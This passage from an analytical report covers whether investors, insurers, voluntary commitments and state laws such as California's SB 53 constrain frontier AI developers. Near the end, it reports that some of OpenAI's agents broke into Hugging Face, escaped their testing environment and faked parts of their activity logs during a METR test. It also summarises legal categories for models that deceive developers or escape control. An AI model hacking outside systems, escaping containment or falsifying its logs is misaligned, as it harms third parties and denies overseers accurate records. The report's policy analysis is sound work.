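Liability is harder to rule out as a motive. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits whatever Congress does, and OpenAI was already defending the wrongful-death cases over ChatGPT. Fear of more lawsuits could explain much of its caution in August and September. It could also explain some of Anthropic's caution over Mythos, though victims would have had trouble proving that Mythos had helped the attacker.

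Companies also have commercial reasons to wait. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its training. Even a company indifferent to the public might postpone an expensive training run until it could store the weights securely. The alignment work and misuse classifiers protect other people more directly, but according to Tech Trenches, the prospectus gave theft as the reason for the delay.

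Critics suspect a broader commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. An industry-wide slowdown suits the leader because it gives rivals less chance to catch up. This objection applies to the call for common limits but not to the holds themselves, since a leader that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's reputation for care may have offset some of that disadvantage, and its shares rose on the morning of the announcement.

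The remaining explanation is the leaders' own convictions, which Klein and Leffler's model doesn't include. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months. The company gave up sales to reduce a risk borne mainly by strangers, and it did so before the public pressure of the summer and autumn. Conviction probably wasn't its only reason, but the other explanations seem too weak to account for such a long delay.

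Amodei's convictions also give him a reason to continue developing AI. He believes that someone can build it safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, so he considers a full stop both impractical and undesirable. Some people who share his fears draw the opposite conclusion. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market listing, more than 100 protesters outside its offices called for a ban on AI that builds its own successors, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The public has to rely on the judgement of whoever runs the company and can't replace that person.

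### Amodei's argument that voluntary steps are not enough

Amodei trusts market pressure more than most advocates of regulation do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a developer adopts a good practice and "market-like forces" push its competitors to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

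There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety commitments. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators slow development relatively little, though, because training can continue while they watch. A delay uses up part of a company's lead, and a rival gains by not copying it. On the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing shared limits on AI, which would bind OpenAI only if they also bound others.

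The recruitment mechanism also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what recruits value. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability draws others into both races. Amodei partly agrees, writing that his approach works best for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

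His September essay separated the parts of a slowdown that one company could carry out alone from those that required agreement. Anthropic would admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Limiting the pace of progress would require agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually between governments, including authoritarian ones. Infobae explains that companies could not safely discuss an agreement among themselves unless the US government exempted them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Existing law may therefore make companies less cautious than they would like to be.

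Amodei still wanted companies to set standards together while legislators worked. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his reason: "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly." By November he was putting more weight on legislation. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to Ya Libnan. He also wants regulation in addition to liability, which he doesn't consider enough by itself.

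Even if four out of five developers held back a dangerous model until it was safe, the fifth could still cause a disaster by releasing one. The race in Qi's model would also give the other four less reason to wait. Voluntary restraint therefore protects strangers only as well as the least careful developer does, whereas a company's customers can at least choose a more careful supplier.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

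## Investors and insurers

Amodei made that proposal eleven days after Anthropic's shares started trading, so the company now has public shareholders who may see a long wait as lost revenue. Investors have more reason than most customers to study what could go wrong at a developer, and assessing such risks is an insurer's business. But both focus mainly on losses they would bear themselves, which may be a small part of the harm.

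### How investors can restrain a developer

Investors can make it more expensive for a developer to raise money. If they expect a careless developer to lose customers or pay damages, they offer less for its shares, and it must sell more of them to raise the same sum. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each for its debut on 19 November, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). At a price 10% lower, it would have needed to sell about 109 million more. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so the lower price would also have reduced the value of their stakes by about $15 billion.

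This pressure is weaker on a company that has plenty of money. Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. The listing and a private sale of shares then raised another $107 billion.

Investors also have little reason to price harm that doesn't affect the company. In the release inequality, they care about L, the future profit at stake, and D, the damages, but not about H, the total harm, unless it hurts something else they own. They can't usefully price the worst case because, as Mowshowitz remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Index funds have a somewhat wider interest, because a fund that holds every large company would lose money if a model helped attackers disrupt the banks. But the fund buys Anthropic's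 shares because they are in an index, so it can't easily sell them in protest.

Shareholders in most companies can vote to replace the directors. At Anthropic, the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares carry no right to profits, elects directors who will make up a majority of the board. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The public, which bought about 7.5% of the outstanding shares in the listing, therefore can't use its votes to make Anthropic more careful or less careful. The second limit may matter more if shareholders become impatient.

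Investors have a stronger position in court. American securities law lets people who bought shares in a public offering recover losses from a materially false prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Such suits could punish a developer for exaggerating its safety testing, which customers can't check. But the money goes to shareholders, not to the people the model harmed, and a company that is frank about a danger hasn't misled anyone about it. The State of AI argues that Anthropic could once discuss existential risk with little consequence, almost as a form of branding, and that the prospectus changed this because management can be held liable for what it says there. The same liability encourages companies to list many risks, since shareholders who were warned of a risk can't easily claim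 they were misled about it.

A listed company must also publish audited accounts, report its results every quarter and disclose certain information that a reasonable investor would consider important. What counts as important depends partly on the company's size. An accident that caused $500 million of damage to third parties would equal about 0.04% of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. Unless the accident also threatened the company's reputation or brought in regulators, shareholders might never hear of it.

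### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Some of the warnings fit the theory of market discipline well. Anthropic said that inadequate safety measures could lead to incidents, regulatory intervention and harm to its reputation. It also said that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models had caused no harm. Tirole analyzed this problem of shared reputation, which the prospectus presents as a risk to shareholders.

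Other passages show why delay is expensive. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a September draft in which Anthropic said that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that customers mostly pay by use while many computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash and even in default. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, will alone cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. Anthropic can use its chips for other work while it postpones pretraining, but it owes the money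 even if a delayed release brings in fewer customers.

Anthropic was more guarded about the value of safety work. In the draft, it said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety. It had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

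Mowshowitz reads the public prospectus as committing Anthropic to admit evaluators. Apart from the delay disclosed there, he thinks the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thinks it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By contrast, in his November essay for a wider audience, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The prospect of shareholders may have affected Anthropic's statements more than its actions.

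Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this status might lead some investors to discount the shares. It should make a costly delay easier for directors to defend, but it doesn't require them to delay.

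Despite the status and the warnings, investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to an analyst quoted in The National. Anthropic set the price above its initial range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had been seeking $2 trillion in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). AI shares had weakened in the meantime, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference, if any, was a discount for safety risks.

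Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos did not deter investors either. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, put the company's value at around $380 billion in April and thought withholding the model might pay off in the long run. Its last private round before the listing valued it at $965 billion. Rapid growth probably explains most of the increase. Third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

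Some of the largest investors may particularly dislike delay. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC together bought the $26 billion of shares Anthropic sold privately. All earn money from the chips or computing capacity that AI developers use, so they stand to gain when Anthropic trains and sells more.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. They fell below the offer price on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. On Friday 27 November they rose about 11%. They rose another 15.9% to $106.45 on Monday, when Amodei announced the delay in pretraining, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

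Economists use event studies to test whether a piece of news moved a share price. They first use the share's past returns, usually over several months, to estimate how it normally moves with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is then

AR = R − (α + β·R_m),

where R is the share's return that day and R_m is the market's. β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Researchers compare AR with the share's ordinary daily swings to see whether it is unusual. They also need to know when investors first learned the news, and to rule out other important news at the same time. A study of many similar events is more reliable than a study of one, because unrelated news tends to average out.

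Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before 30 November, far too few to estimate α or β. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% that Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If α is 0 and β is 1, the abnormal return was about 14.4%. The shares were already volatile, having risen 11% on the previous trading day and 17% on their first. If their typical daily swing, measured by the standard deviation, was 8% (a figure chosen only for illustration), the abnormal return was 1.8 standard deviations, slightly below the two or so that researchers usually look for.

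The announcement wasn't entirely new either, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its prospectus five weeks earlier. There was also plenty of other news:

- The index provider MSCI was about to add Anthropic to its main indexes after the close, and funds that follow them would need to buy the shares, as EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) explains.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.
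- AI shares in general were recovering from a slump.

Market commentators disagreed about the delay. MarketBeat's automated summary counted it as bad news for the shares. According to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), some investors apparently found it reassuring because it eased their fear of regulation, but the investment site Motley Fool said explicitly that Amodei's essay wasn't driving the price.

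The rise was also so large that a six-week delay can hardly explain it. It added roughly $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, about eleven times its third-quarter revenue. At most, it shows that other factors outweighed any selling caused by the delay. The shares might have risen further without the delay.

### OpenAI's fundraising after the break-in

OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so much of the evidence about its investors comes from leaks. In March it closed a funding round with $122 billion of commitments, at a valuation of $852 billion. In September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December it had lowered both targets and was still struggling to close the round, according to the Financial Times.

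| Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| New targets of $20bn in funding and a $1.25tn valuation | Financial Times report based on six unnamed people |
| Operating loss of about $13.5bn in the latest quarter | The same report |
| Run rate of $50bn in September, nearly $20bn below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier | Financial Times report of private statements to investors |
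| Run rate up more than 70% in the third quarter | OpenAI |
| 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay | OpenAI |

Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار* describes the sourcing of the funding report, and *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) gives the revised run rate. If the growth OpenAI claims for the same quarter is right, the revision probably reflects how OpenAI measured its revenue more than it reflects customers leaving.

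Investors reportedly objected to OpenAI's high valuation, losses and unclear financial figures. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* doesn't list the safety incidents among their reasons. Even at the lower valuation, OpenAI was asking investors to pay 47% more than in March for the same stake.

Anthropic's Claude had also hacked outside organisations, but investors still gave the company more than $100 billion in November. Sky News Arabia reports that Anthropic's operating loss in the latest quarter was $567 million, a small fraction of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, and its incidents were smaller, but the difference in losses is enough to explain why investors preferred it.

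The incidents may have affected OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing. In September, the Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had signalled the company wouldn't go ahead because of mounting safety risks. TechCentral.ie instead reported that OpenAI had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027 because of Anthropic's listing. If the first explanation is right, safety concerns at least delayed OpenAI's access to public investors, though the delay was apparently the company's own choice.

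### How an insurer can change a developer's behaviour

An insurer that covers a developer's liability stands to lose money when the developer has to compensate strangers it has harmed. To limit its losses, the insurer can charge careful developers lower premiums, inspect developers before offering cover, make them pay the first part of any loss, or exclude dangerous activities from the policy.

But insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the invented example, the threat of $40 billion in damages added $0.4 billion to the developer's expected loss, which was enough to stop the release. If a policy covers those damages for a fixed premium, the developer counts only the $0.2 billion in lost future profit and releases the model. If the insurer notices the shortcut and raises the premium by $0.4 billion, the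 developer again withholds the model. If the insurer underestimates the risk and adds only $0.1 billion, the developer still releases it.

Compulsory insurance can do more than liability alone if the developer couldn't pay the full damages. A company with only $10 billion available would count $0.1 billion in expected damages instead of $0.4 billion, and would release the model. If the law required it to insure for the full $40 billion, an accurate premium would add the missing $0.3 billion to its costs.

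An exclusion in an insurance policy leaves the risk with the developer. A company that can afford the damages still has a reason to avoid them, but it doesn't get the insurer's inspections or advice. If a company can't afford them, its incentive to avoid them is weak, and an exclusion doesn't strengthen it unless customers or lenders refuse to deal with companies that lack cover.

### When the insurance market needs help

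In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but didn't fund the research.

In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer can correct this. The insurer has less to correct when a product harms its own buyers, or when the possible losses are small, because market pressure already adds to the threat of liability. If Trout is right, insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, where pressure from customers is weakest.

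Whether insurers achieve this depends on the kind of company and risk they cover, the kind of insurer, and how insurers compete. In Trout's examples, some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their clients, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged clients to avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information.

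Trout emphasises problems in frontier AI other than developers' inability to pay damages, which is the textbook reason for compulsory insurance. Developers invest too little in safety research, partly because rivals share the benefits. They are also racing for market share, an accident at one would damage the reputation of all, and young companies tend to be overconfident. An insurer covering several developers could pay for research that helps them all, and it has no reason to share their founders' optimism.

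Ability to pay may not be the main problem for the richest developers. Anthropic held enough money in June to pay the $40 billion in the invented example three times over, but not enough to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. If the company failed, victims would also have to compete for its money with computing providers, to whom Mowshowitz estimates it has committed roughly $800 billion.

Trout doesn't expect the market to provide suitable cover by itself, because insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident. If nobody will insure the worst accidents, developers won't face higher premiums for neglecting precautions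 against them.

Trout proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine risks. A single specialised insurer would cover the few large developers, so it wouldn't have to underprice the risk to keep their business. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries, because using one would leave the risk inside the same company.

Trout writes that the insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others, because they would all help pay for any member's disaster. But the developers would also own the insurer that inspects them, and while racing each other to release, they might all prefer lenient inspections.

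## Company safety policies before and after they became law

Insurers and auditors need a standard to inspect a developer against, and developers wrote most of the standards in frontier AI themselves. Since 2023 the largest companies have published safety frameworks and signed joint commitments, which at first were only promises. On 1 January 2026 California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. The same kind of document can therefore be compared as a promise and as a legal duty, but only roughly, because over the same period the models also became much more capable and the companies had far more revenue at stake.

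### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included letting testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, protecting the weights of unreleased models, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and publishing reports on what their models can do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

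In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, then settled the rest with their colleagues.

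The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

All 16 companies described what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also advertises it. Companies did much worse on precautions that customers can't see. They averaged only 17% on the security of model weights, and 11 of them got no points. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right. The other five companies got at most two points out of three, so the average for all 16 can't be above 21%.) Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough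 resources or authority.

The 53% figure is not the share of promises that companies kept. They had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a missing point may mean that a company did the work but didn't disclose it. Some secrecy about weight security is sensible. Other points were too easy to earn. Many companies scored well on marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, because the first companies to sign may already have been doing most of what they promised.

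The scores measure how much an outsider could confirm, and market discipline depends on that. A customer who wanted to buy from the developer with the best-protected weights could find almost no information to base that choice on.

### Late reports and loosened promises

Between March 2025 and February 2026, four frontier developers fell short of a safety commitment or loosened one.

Google had promised the White House that it would report on each significant new model. In March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in what it called an experimental release, and about three weeks later it published the model card, a short report on the model's abilities and safety. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. The episode was embarrassing, but there is no sign that Google lost customers over it.

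xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, and published one in August. It had also missed its own May deadline for finishing a safety framework. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release publicly, which rivals' staff seldom do. But within a week of the launch the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's, and six months later investors gave the company $20 billion.

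In April 2025 OpenAI loosened its written safety commitments by adding a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A reasonable argument for the clause is that one company's filters protect few people if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence what the others do, as in the race that Qi models. OpenAI's users didn't visibly object, and their number kept growing that summer.

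Anthropic made the largest change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, removed the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Three days later the Pentagon's deadline passed, and Claude reached the top of Apple's app chart as people rewarded Anthropic for standing by its principles. Many of them had probably never heard of the pledge. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May.

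None of the four companies lost enough business or capital for outsiders to detect. Growth may have hidden some losses, and safety staff may have thought less of their employers. Still, the companies' published promises seem to have given customers little they could enforce.

A policy's text is also an unreliable guide to what a company does. Anthropic was already holding back Mythos in the month it removed its pledge, and it delayed its next model in November even though no pledge required it to. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, although its framework had become more flexible the year before. A pledge matters most when a company's leaders would prefer to break it, and those cases are the hardest to observe.

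### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 as a successor to his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress had urged the veto and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits. Wiener left these out of SB 53, which mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing and to keep their word. An early version passed the state senate 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

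The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. By Sacra's estimate, xAI alone would have been close to that threshold at the end of 2025, but X's advertising revenue probably puts it well over.

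A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including:

- how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does then
- how it reviews those decisions before a release or extensive internal use
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
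- how it handles models that get around its own oversight.

The law lets each company set its own danger thresholds and safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of an earlier draft of the bill that it set no particular standards for these frameworks and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A framework with high danger thresholds and weak safeguards can therefore satisfy the law, provided the company follows it.

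The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. The suicides linked to GPT-4o and the images made by Grok fall outside this definition.

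By the time the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. This second requirement is one of the few rules in American law that apply to a frontier model before customers have access to it.

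The company must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and people are hurt or killed as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes actual harm.
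3. The developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries on internal use through public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual account of the incidents without naming the companies. SB 53 may therefore give officials a good deal of information that customers and investors never see.

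Staff get stronger protection under the law. A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. Kodama and Chen (2026) add in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that an older California law protects every employee in the state who reports a violation, including a breach of the company's own published safety policy.

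The law's most useful effect may be that an engineer who notices that a company has skipped a test it had promised to run can now report a possible violation of law, with protection against being fired for doing so. Before 2026, the engineer could complain only that the company had broken its promise.

A company that breaks its framework, misses a report or makes a false statement about its compliance can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case. A false statement is excused if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

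Applied to the four earlier cases, the law would have made more difference to late reports than to loosened policies.

| Conduct | Probable result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Google publishes its report three weeks late | A violation, unless Google could show that the release was mainly for evaluating the model |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a report | A violation |
| OpenAI adds a clause about rivals' safeguards | Lawful, if OpenAI publishes the change and its reasons |
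| Anthropic removes its pledge to pause | Lawful, on the same condition |

A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the change and a justification for it. The law doesn't require advance notice, so a company could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model the same day and explain the change almost a month later.

### What a $1 million fine can do

In May 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $47 billion, or about $89,000 a minute, so the maximum fine for one violation equalled about 11 minutes of revenue. By the third quarter, when quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, the fine equalled less than eight minutes.

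The fine barely affects the release inequality. To make the developer in the invented example hold back, fines would have to add $0.3 billion to its expected loss. That would take 300 violations, each certain to bring the maximum penalty. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, and a court might treat a long breach as many violations, but hundreds seem unlikely for a single release.

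A court finding that a developer broke its safety framework would be far more credible than an accusation from a campaign group. Business customers could cite it when they renegotiate contracts, and investors could use it in a suit over misleading statements. Such a finding raises d in the inequality, the chance that outsiders blame the company, but a court can make one only if someone brings a case.

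### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, which means that it might help someone cause significant damage. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

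OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability and therefore didn't need the safeguards. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

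Critics attacked both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing long tasks alone. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal experts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) described the model as able to "take on long-running tasks". This is consistent with OpenAI's defence, since a model can work for a long time under supervision, but it makes the missing definition more important.

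Without the relevant test results, an outsider can't say who was right. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI gave its interpretation of the framework in the report on the model that the interpretation exempted. If OpenAI knew that the wording was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release, which SB 53 would have allowed.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public penalty or ruling has followed. The allegation brought OpenAI some awkward coverage, and the company closed its $122 billion funding round a few weeks later.

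### An incident the law didn't cover

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, although the break-in looked like the kind of event the law was meant for.

That reading is debatable. The fourth kind of incident covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even without injury or damage. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking skill. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because this test had a different purpose. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed enough added risk, and its officials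 evidently thought it didn't.

A legal duty to report the attack would have added little, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the day after it identified its agents, while the law would have given it until 4 August to tell the state in confidence. Information about earlier months would have been more useful. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May but limited the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, to 18 days in June and July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, so they could learn much less about the company than about the agents.

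Seven months after California's transparency law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in in September. He served a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, claiming that its poorly secured testing was a public nuisance and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that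 the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

Both claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53, and press accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. The more important request is for an order forcing OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. Such an order would set a legal limit on internal use, which SB 53 leaves to the company's own framework.

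SB 53 has produced no public enforcement action so far. Wiener said in February that it was too early to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By September he was arguing that his vetoed bill would have covered the break-in. By then, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed that bill, were asking the state to strengthen SB 53.

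### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's model closely. The two main differences, according to Kodama and Chen, are that RAISE requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to write more detailed frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At Anthropic's May run rate, $3 million is about 34 minutes of revenue. CSIS noted that RAISE lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. This is a weakness because the law depends on someone noticing when a company departs from its own framework.

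Illinois' SB 315 addresses that weakness differently, by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who can ask for records doesn't have to wait for an employee to come forward. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined the tests for autonomy and said whether OpenAI's reading of its framework was fair. But an annual audit might have come months after the release. How useful the audits are will also depend on whether auditors may judge the framework itself or only whether the company followed it.

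All of these laws could also disappear if Congress preempts them.

### California regulates the auditors

California has started by regulating who may audit AI companies. The two laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 don't require any company to have an audit. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

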